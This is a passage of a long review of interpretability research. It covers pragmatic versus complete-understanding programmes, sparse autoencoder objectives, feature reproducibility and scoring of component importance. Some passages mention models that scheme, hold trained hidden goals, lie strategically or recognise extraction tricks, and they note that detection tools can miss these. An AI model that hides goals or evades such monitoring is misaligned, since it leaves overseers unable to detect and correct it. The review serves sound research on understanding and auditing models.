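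Gao and Nanda both replied to Bushnaq. Gao mostly agreed and proposed, as a second measure, testing whether people could explain when each feature becomes active. Nanda thought researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAEs. Gao and Nanda saw much the same problem, but by the end of 2025, Gao was looking for stricter internal measures while Nanda had turned to external tasks.

Results on the tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would be more robust than an ordinary one when the data changed. This was mostly false, and results on removing knowledge from a model were similarly poor. But SAEs and related tools were good at uncovering things no one was looking for, including evidence of planning and features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that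 a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the classifiers' failure to "identification", the problem of pinning down one answer, rather than to SAEs as such. If several sets of features fit the training data equally well, those data can't determine which set will still work on new data. If this diagnosis is right, the task correctly revealed a failure but not its cause, and a researcher who relied only on the task result might abandon a method that could work with better data.

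The team decided to give SAEs lower priority because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". Experiments can show that SAE classifiers generalize poorly, but whether to stop because of that also depends on what else researchers could do with the time and how much they value unexpected discoveries.

### Gao's case for complete understanding

Gao gives two reasons to aim for complete understanding. First, several explanations can fit a model's behaviour, as when a model might be scheming, and seeing the mechanism could show which one is right. Gao compares this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows a program's internal state, instead of adding one print statement after another. Second, future AI may be very different from today's models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

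Nobody has a precise definition of complete understanding, so Gao proposes to measure progress with two families of tests:

- **Feature quality:** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to predict its activity, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real activity. If the explanation is good, the model should work as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** Researchers check that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In a demanding version called causal scrubbing, they swap in activity from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter.

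According to Gao, every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers could think of. The plan is to start with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares newer circuits with the IOI circuit, whose 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The IOI explanation also left out the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also used stricter ablations, based on averages over all of the training text. Wang and colleagues averaged over task-like sentences, which preserved whatever those sentences had in common. The team's circuits are often simple enough for a person to understand fully in a day.

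But Gao's team trained new models with very few connections, which makes them easier to understand, whereas the other result came from GPT-2 small, an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges that this difference makes the two results harder to compare, and guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models.

More importantly for the goal of explaining everything, the team also admits that randomly selected neurons and connections are "generally not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits it isolated. The six-part circuits are therefore a poor guide to the rest of even these specially trained models. A programme that aims to explain the whole network can still suffer from streetlight interpretability if it reports progress mainly on the parts that people managed to isolate.

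*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests random neurons directly, in another model designed to have sparse activity. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description from the passages that activated it most. The language model then had to sort 20 new passages, using only the description, into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that didn't. The average accuracy was 86.6%, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, so the ordinary model must have scored about 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

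This is substantial progress on random neurons, but the test is easier than Gao's. One of the neurons responds to planning verbs such as "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss". That description might be enough to sort the passages correctly but not to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each verb, and the rest of the network may depend on those differences in strength.

### Whether anyone can understand a whole network

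A commenter on Gao's post argued that complete understanding is impossible. If it means being able to answer any question about a model, a person would have to hold all of the model's detail in mind, and models absorb an enormous amount of detail from the world. If the person could instead look up the relevant parts for each question, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. They could settle for an answer that is probably right, but the commenter saw little difference between that and pragmatic interpretability.

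The second step is the hardest to answer. Engineers can't hold a whole computer processor in mind either, but they designed its parts to interact in limited ways, so they can safely ignore most of it when answering a particular question. No one designed a trained network that way, and the backup heads in the IOI work show that a seemingly idle part can take over from another. Gao hopes that researchers will find recurring patterns in small models and use them to understand larger ones. Such patterns would provide some of the order that a processor gets from its design. Gao also admits that complete understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth pursuing because success would be so valuable.

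Some newer results make the bet look better. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job, for example whether related idioms in two languages count as one or two. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

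A network may not be readable as a whole even if each of its parts is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 models had to keep active on each token to stay within a fixed rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone who knew what every neuron does would still have to follow many more of them at once in a larger model.

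This may be why estimates of current understanding differ so widely. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded to Cammarata by estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both estimates could be right, because Cammarata's 90% is about whether individual parts have a job that people can name.

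The pragmatic team has a much lower target. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other techniques for the rest. That might be enough to monitor a model for common problems, but not to show that it has no hidden goal, since the goal could be among the concepts the tools miss.

A third group would have another AI do the understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. With enough data, the assistant might understand the whole model even though no person could. But people would still receive a selection, and what the assistant selects would depend on the predictions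 and questions it was trained on.

### When a measure stops tracking the goal

Both programmes depend on proxy measures. Nanda and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically.

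They find a similar weakness in a study they admire, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers look for it. These researchers received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Such a search would not necessarily help find a goal that arose by itself in a future model.

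A commenter on the pragmatic post gave another reason to expect proxies to fail. One way to extract a secret from a current model is to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works well now, but a more capable model might recognize the trick. A task on today's models could then favour the methods that will stop working first. The pragmatic team's answer is to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the North Star, and to replace the task when it does.

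The team also allows researchers to choose the proxy task after making a discovery. The attempt at the task can still fail, so the task is a real test, but it is a much weaker one if researchers try several tasks and report only the one that worked.

Gao's programme has the same problem in a different place. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the measures as scores improve, and faithfulness scores already have known limits. Researchers also have little incentive to adopt a stricter test, because a paper that explains a familiar kind of circuit more rigorously looks no more impressive than earlier papers. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more, which would require reviewers to change what they reward.

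### Judging research by what people can do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a broader version of the pragmatic criterion. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They grade work by how precisely it describes the action and how well researchers have tested whether the action helps.

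Under this definition, an explanation's actionability depends on the alternatives. Suppose developers can use a circuit to stop a model from giving a certain kind of wrong answer. If someone then finds a prompt that does the same, the circuit becomes less actionable, though no less accurate. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods compared with such alternatives. They complain that researchers usually compare these methods with one another, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than those methods did.

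Actionability also depends on whose decisions matter. A developer may want to know which training examples to remove, a doctor whether a diagnosis relies on relevant symptoms, and a regulator whether a system complies with the law. Nanda's team gives priority to safety, and some researchers see more capable models as a harmful side effect. Orgad and colleagues also count better performance as a success. One of their examples is a study that found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. People who agree that interpretability should be useful could therefore rank the same findings in opposite orders.

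Critics worry that choosing projects by their usefulness will lead to less understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than trying a few prompts, and if researchers judge both by how much they improve the same metric, the internal work will often do worse. The projects that survive may not be the ones that teach people the most. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the situation to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. Craftsmen there made very useful spectacles, but Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter.

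A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post. The corrected story still supports research without a practical goal, but suggests such research needs a good question. It is also a single famous success, and there is no record of how many people pursued their curiosity and found nothing.

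The pragmatists accept much of this. Nanda and colleagues think undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they claim that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher would achieve more by being practical. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, such as predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues also call exploratory work "imperative" and classify the IOI study as exploratory.

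If reviewers give extra credit for actionability, exploratory work can continue alongside actionable work, but if they require it, a study like the IOI paper, which proposed no action, would be hard to publish. Orgad and colleagues list the absence of such a requirement among the reasons the field has had so little practical effect, though they don't ask for one.

Researchers can ask both questions about the same units. After finding that neurons rarely add unrelated concepts, Shone and Dunlap tested them on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. A classifier would usually be the better choice for detecting harmful text, but someone trying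 to understand the model could learn more from the neurons.

### Whether aiming at everything avoids choosing

If researchers could explain an entire network, they wouldn't need to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. Streetlight interpretability would no longer distort the results, because no part of the network would be left unexplained. People with different aims could also use the same account. The pragmatic programme lacks this advantage, since its findings always reflect the problems that someone considered important.

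Until then, researchers who aim for complete understanding also have to choose what to explain. Gao's team explained selected behaviours in small, specially trained models, and it could choose the next behaviour for reasons of safety, curiosity or convenience. Gao also wants complete understanding partly for practical reasons, hoping it will expose scheming and make safety methods last. Nanda's team states its aims at the start, so readers can take them into account, whereas the goal of explaining everything can make an unfinished collection of circuits look more neutral than it is.

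Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a theoretical programme in which the choice of aim comes at the end. Researchers at ARC hope to detect structure as a model acquires it during training, and to use that structure to estimate how the model will behave without waiting for examples. They would then calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it. They could use the same estimation method whatever they cared about, but they would have to decide which failures count as catastrophic before calculating that probability.

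Even a complete explanation would need a tolerance for error. Gao's tests require that a model still works after researchers replace parts of it with their explanation, and no realistic replacement will be perfect. Suppose an explanation reproduces a model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs. Someone studying how models process grammar could count that as complete. But if the other 0.1% included the only inputs on which the model helps to build a weapon, a safety researcher would say the explanation had left out the most important part. Barez and colleagues say the choice between research programmes depends partly on how much uncertainty people can tolerate, and so does the decision to call an explanation complete.

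## How the method for finding features decides which features exist

Researchers have to divide a network into parts whether they study a behaviour for its usefulness or hope to explain the whole network. Many use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which don't need a list of concepts to look for. But an SAE doesn't simply record whatever features the network has, because researchers have to define a good dictionary of features before training starts, and different definitions produce different features.

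### The training objective

Suppose that one layer of a network produces a list of activations, x. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The W's and b's are weights that the SAE learns. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero (some versions also remove small positive ones), so most features are inactive on any given input. The result is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in the code:

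x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the loss that training tries to minimize. Without a term that some versions add to revive unused features, it is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², favours features that account for large or frequent parts of the activations, because those reduce the error most. The sparsity penalty, S, favours features that allow a short code, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter code. Some versions fix the number of active features instead of penalizing it. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

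The loss has no term for concepts or for how the network later uses the activations. Researchers hope that the features that give short, accurate codes are also the ones the network uses.

### One feature or two

A small example, adapted from one Leask and colleagues discuss, shows how much depends on λ. Suppose a network represents "blue" with one number and "square" with another. A blue square produces the activations (1, 1), a blue circle (1, 0) and a red square (0, 1). The data consist of eight blue squares, one blue circle and one red square, and S counts the active features.

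With separate features for "blue" and "square", an SAE can reproduce every input exactly. It activates two features for each blue square and one for each of the other inputs, for a total of 18 activations. With a single merged feature for "blue square", it needs only one activation per input, or 10 in total. But its best reconstruction of the blue circle is then (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, and the red square adds the same error.

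| Dictionary | Total error | Features used | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square" | 0 | 18 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| "Blue square" only | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Of the first two dictionaries, the one with separate concepts has the lower loss when λ is below 0.125, and the merged one has the lower loss when λ is above 0.125, even though the network is the same.

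A bigger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The dictionary with all three features has the lowest loss at any positive λ, and it represents a blue square with a single feature, although the network built it from two parts. In Leask and colleagues' version of the example, an SAE with a large enough dictionary may learn nine combinations of colour and shape instead of three colours and three shapes.

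Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the level of sparsity has a correct value. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE that could use 11 features per input learned the true ones exactly. When they allowed only five, it learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. These mixtures had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary when the limit is too low, and they prove that this holds generally in their setting.

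For real models, where no one knows the true features, they also propose choosing the level of sparsity at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, individual features were also best at detecting known concepts at about this level. They conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. If they are right, evidence rather than taste can settle how sparse an SAE should be. But their argument assumes that networks represent concepts as nearly perpendicular directions and add them together, and that assumption needs separate support.

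### What "unsupervised" learning assumes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that SAE training is theory-laden, meaning that its results depend on the researchers' prior assumptions. Machine learning researchers call the training unsupervised, but only because no one labels the data. The argument starts from the general result that no method can separate the factors underlying the data without assumptions about the data's structure, because too many sets of factors fit equally well. An SAE gets an answer by assuming that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (the activations are a weighted sum of directions).

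TopK and some other versions also rely on the assumption that small activations are rarely important. Ayonrinde called this the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic" in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), but conceded that a small activation might be critically important in a particular context. A TopK SAE would discard such an activation before anyone could measure its effect on the network's output.

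Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what three common versions take for granted:

| Version | How it shortens the code | What it assumes about concepts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero, with a penalty on the rest | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts with curved boundaries |
| JumpReLU | Learns a minimum value for each feature | The same | The same |
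| TopK | Keeps the k largest values | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions | Simple and complex concepts side by side |

Real networks seem to violate these assumptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while a concept such as truth may need only one. Hindupur and colleagues argue that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". In experiments ranging from artificial data to real activations, they found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them. They designed a version that recovered some of these concepts.

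Researchers can also choose whether to treat a concept as a direction at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts methods that do this with methods that treat concepts as points. For the days of the week, whose activations form a circle, a direction-based method looks for a few directions that together span the circle's plane, while a point-based method places landmarks around the circle. Both could describe the same activations well, but they would give a researcher different lists of features.

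### How assumptions let values in

A claim can be theory-laden without being value-laden. A thermometer reading depends on a theory of how mercury expands, but not on whether anyone wants warm weather. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation theory-laden because it depends on the concepts and assumptions people start with, and value-laden because it depends on what those people want to do with it. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept any amount of theory-ladenness, provided that researchers choose their assumptions for epistemic reasons.

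The choice of theoretical assumptions depends on values when the evidence doesn't settle which to adopt and people choose according to their aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two reasons for adopting an assumption: it probably fits the data, or it makes the results easier for people to understand. Fit with the data is an epistemic reason. Ease of understanding can be one too, but it depends on who needs to understand the network and why, which may be a practical or moral matter.

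Values can also enter through the kinds of error an assumption causes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, since these do the most to reduce the average error.

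Someone who wants to know what a network usually represents might reasonably accept this bias, but an auditor looking for a rare sign of deception should not, because the SAE is most likely to miss that kind of feature. Anyone who decides that the loss function is good enough for an audit is also deciding that missing rare features is acceptable, even though the loss function itself contains no moral judgement.

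### The same data, different features

If features belong to the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

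Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

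The two SAEs shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more features.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt the first feature.

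Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Their results are stronger evidence that dictionaries are incomplete than that the features aren't real. If a network has many more features than fit in one dictionary, two SAEs could each find a different selection of real ones. The SAEs could also differ because many of their features are products of the starting weights, and overlap alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

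### The search for canonical units

If the dictionaries were just too small, larger ones should come closer to a full list. To test this, Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

Researchers tested completeness by moving features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some of these features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already contained the same information. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed some information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

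To test whether features are atomic, they trained another SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the Albert Einstein feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

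So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and the large ones contained compounds like the "blue square" feature. But the evidence for compounds is less direct. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions it analysed, and it was built on the assumption that these directions are sparse sums of parts. A method built that way will tend to find such parts, and the network may still use "Einstein" as a single unit.

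Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits their task. Researchers can test which size works best for a given task. But one who wants to remove a broad topic from a model and one who wants to trace a single fact may choose different sizes, and so find different features in the same activations. The value-free ideal allows researchers to choose a task according to their own aims, but here that choice also affects what they say the network contains.

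### Plausible features in random networks

Another reason to believe in a feature is that someone can say what it responds to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is good evidence about what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights.

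A language model explained 100 sampled features from each sparse autoencoder, basing each explanation on examples of text that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

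The test does discriminate to some extent. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to around chance. This suggests that the plausible features found in random networks come from the text. A random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The explanation is then accurate, but it describes a pattern that the network merely passes along.

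Heap and colleagues did find that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They stress that SAEs may well capture what a network has learned, but that average explanation scores can't show that they do.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, they gave each feature a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher during training. SAEs restricted in ways like this scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. A limit of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so these SAEs could learn something, but an SAE can score well without being free to find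 the right directions.

### Unstable features in stable regions

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) think the pessimism has gone too far. In *Position*, they argue that the field should make consistency between runs a standard test, and that SAEs can pass it. They trained TopK SAEs on a language model's activations and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features from different runs. This can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features whose similarity was above a threshold.

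Song and colleagues also draw on a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. If every input is an exact sum of at most k features, no two such sums coincide and the data are varied enough, then any two dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly must be the same except for the order and scale of their features. So there can be a single correct dictionary even when it has more features than the space has dimensions. But no real SAE reproduces its data perfectly, and the assumption that a network's activations are sums of this kind is in dispute.

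In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with different seeds, and estimated how often a feature similar to each one appeared in the other runs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

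Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because these are active less often. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but the space they spanned stayed largely the same, much as two people can draw different grids on the same map. To check that this could produce the instability they saw, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different SAEs agreed almost perfectly on the 80. They also found the plane but divided it into different features, each of which reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that a concept that needs several dimensions can have more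 than one valid set of features.

If this is what happens in GPT-2, a researcher can attribute the shared region to the network even though the particular features in it depend on the seed. But the region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spanned about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Saying that something lies in that region is much less informative than naming a feature. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

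Their most important result for the dispute may be a comparison with a randomly initialized GPT-2. SAEs trained on that network still produced features with good explanation scores, but few of those features were stable. Checking whether features reappeared therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which checking for plausible explanations could not do.

Training an SAE many times to see which features reappear takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that six measurements from a single run predict fairly well which features will reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how many similar features a feature has in its own dictionary. Features with more similar neighbors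 tended to be more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

### More data

Perhaps the remaining disagreement would disappear with enough training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting it did not: the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. These are their results for two types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature:

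| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. An SAE can therefore do its training task nearly as well as the reference with mostly different features, so low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the features are right. It is encouraging that agreement with the reference rises with more data, but the reference is just another SAE, so matching it doesn't establish that the features match the network.

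Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss has a single best set of features, apart from their order. The theorem has to assume this, so it can't show that more data will lead to a unique set of features in a real network.

The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations to be as varied as possible, the features had better explanation scores than with random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were generally worse. So a researcher who wants features that are easy to describe has reason to train on different data from one who wants accurate reconstructions.

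### How much belongs to the network

The strongest candidates for features of the network itself are those that reappear in nearly every run of the method, whatever the starting weights. They mostly disappear when the network's own weights are random, and removing them affects the network's predictions. These results are much better evidence than a convincing description of the feature.

But all the SAEs in such a comparison have the same loss, the same data and usually the same dictionary size. If a merged "blue square" feature lowers the loss, SAEs with different seeds may all learn it, and it will look stable. The level of sparsity alone can greatly change how many features are stable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features in their SAEs for a small Pythia model were stable with 64 active at a time, and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256 (where most of the dictionary was also almost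 inactive). A claim that a network contains a certain feature is better supported if the feature still appears when the dictionary size, the level of sparsity and the type of SAE change.

Dependence on a random seed isn't itself an influence of values, since the seed doesn't reflect anyone's aims. But it makes cherry-picking easier, because a researcher who hopes to find a feature for deception can train ten SAEs and publish the one that has it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a claim rests on individual features. These checks would expose such cherry-picking, but not a preference built into the loss that all ten SAEs share.

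## How components are scored for importance and where the list is cut

A feature can reappear in every run and still have nothing to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. To find the components that matter, researchers give each one an importance score, rank them, and cut the list at a length people can read. Four scores are common:

| Score | Formula | What ranks high | What it can miss |
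|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | a | Components that respond strongly to the input | Weak responses with large effects |
| Ablation effect | M(a + δ) − M(a) | Components whose replacement changes the output | Components with backups |
| Attribution patching | ∇M · δ | Components to which the output is sensitive | Effects that only a large change reveals |
| Indirect influence | B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I | Components with strong paths to the output | Inactive features and effects on attention |

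Here a is the component's activity, δ is the change a researcher makes to it, and M is a number calculated from the output, such as the logit difference in the IOI work. ∇M is how fast M changes with the activity. A is a table of how strongly the parts of the network affect one another on a given prompt.

### Activation size

Researchers can measure activation size in a single run, but a strong activation doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responded strongly to tokens such as "primary". Amplifying it had no meaningful effect on what the model wrote until, at high strength, the model just repeated "school". The researchers got two to three times better results by choosing features for their effect on the output.

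### Ablation effect and backups

Ablation measures that effect directly. A researcher changes a component's activity from a to a + δ and records how much M changes.

The weakness of this score is that it tests each component in an otherwise intact network. Suppose one head writes "Mary" and a second writes it only if the first fails. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

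The backup heads in the IOI circuit come close to this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main name movers together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, slope and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score calculated from these three numbers in the intact network can tell the two apart.

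Their own score is the growth in a component's ablation effect once the main heads are gone:

growth = (effect of removing it after the main heads) − (effect of removing it from the intact network)

This score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated on the intact network. The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

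The method requires a researcher to name the main heads first. Whether to include the backups also depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model normally completes the sentence can leave them out, but stopping the model from completing it that way requires accounting for them.

Backups also occur outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, on ordinary text, models of several sizes and families partly make up for the loss of a head. The repair was imperfect, so ablation usually still had a small effect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a head does little, especially if the score is just below the cut-off.

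### Components that work against the answer

Some IOI heads lower the logit of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how these "negative heads" suppress the copying of names. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads suppress less, which partly offsets the removal.

Whether a negative head is important depends on what researchers want from the circuit. The benchmark used in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) measures circuits in two ways. One measures how well the circuit does the task, so researchers rank connections by their signed scores, which puts the negative ones last. The other measures how closely the circuit behaves like the full model, including whatever lowers the model's performance, so researchers rank connections by the absolute value of their scores.

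Ranking by absolute value sometimes selected too many negative connections and made the circuit less faithful. Nikankin and colleagues therefore reserved a share of the places in the circuit for positive connections, but the best share varied between models and tasks, so they had to tune it each time. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the IOI connections with non-negligible scores also changed sign between samples of the data.

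### Attribution patching

A network can have millions of features, so ablating each one separately often takes too much compute. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of M. The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line. For example, if M = a² and a researcher raises a from 1 to 3, M rises by 8, from 1 to 9. But the slope at a = 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is also 2, gives an estimate of 4.

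In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared such estimates with direct experiments for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest effects. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that detect repeated names had the seventh-largest effect on IOI but ranked 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept only the 20 top-ranked heads would have left it out.

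Their correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the slope changes. In the example with a², this adds the missing 4. For the repeated-name head, the correction only partly repaired the error, but it moved the head from 27th to 12th, inside the cut.

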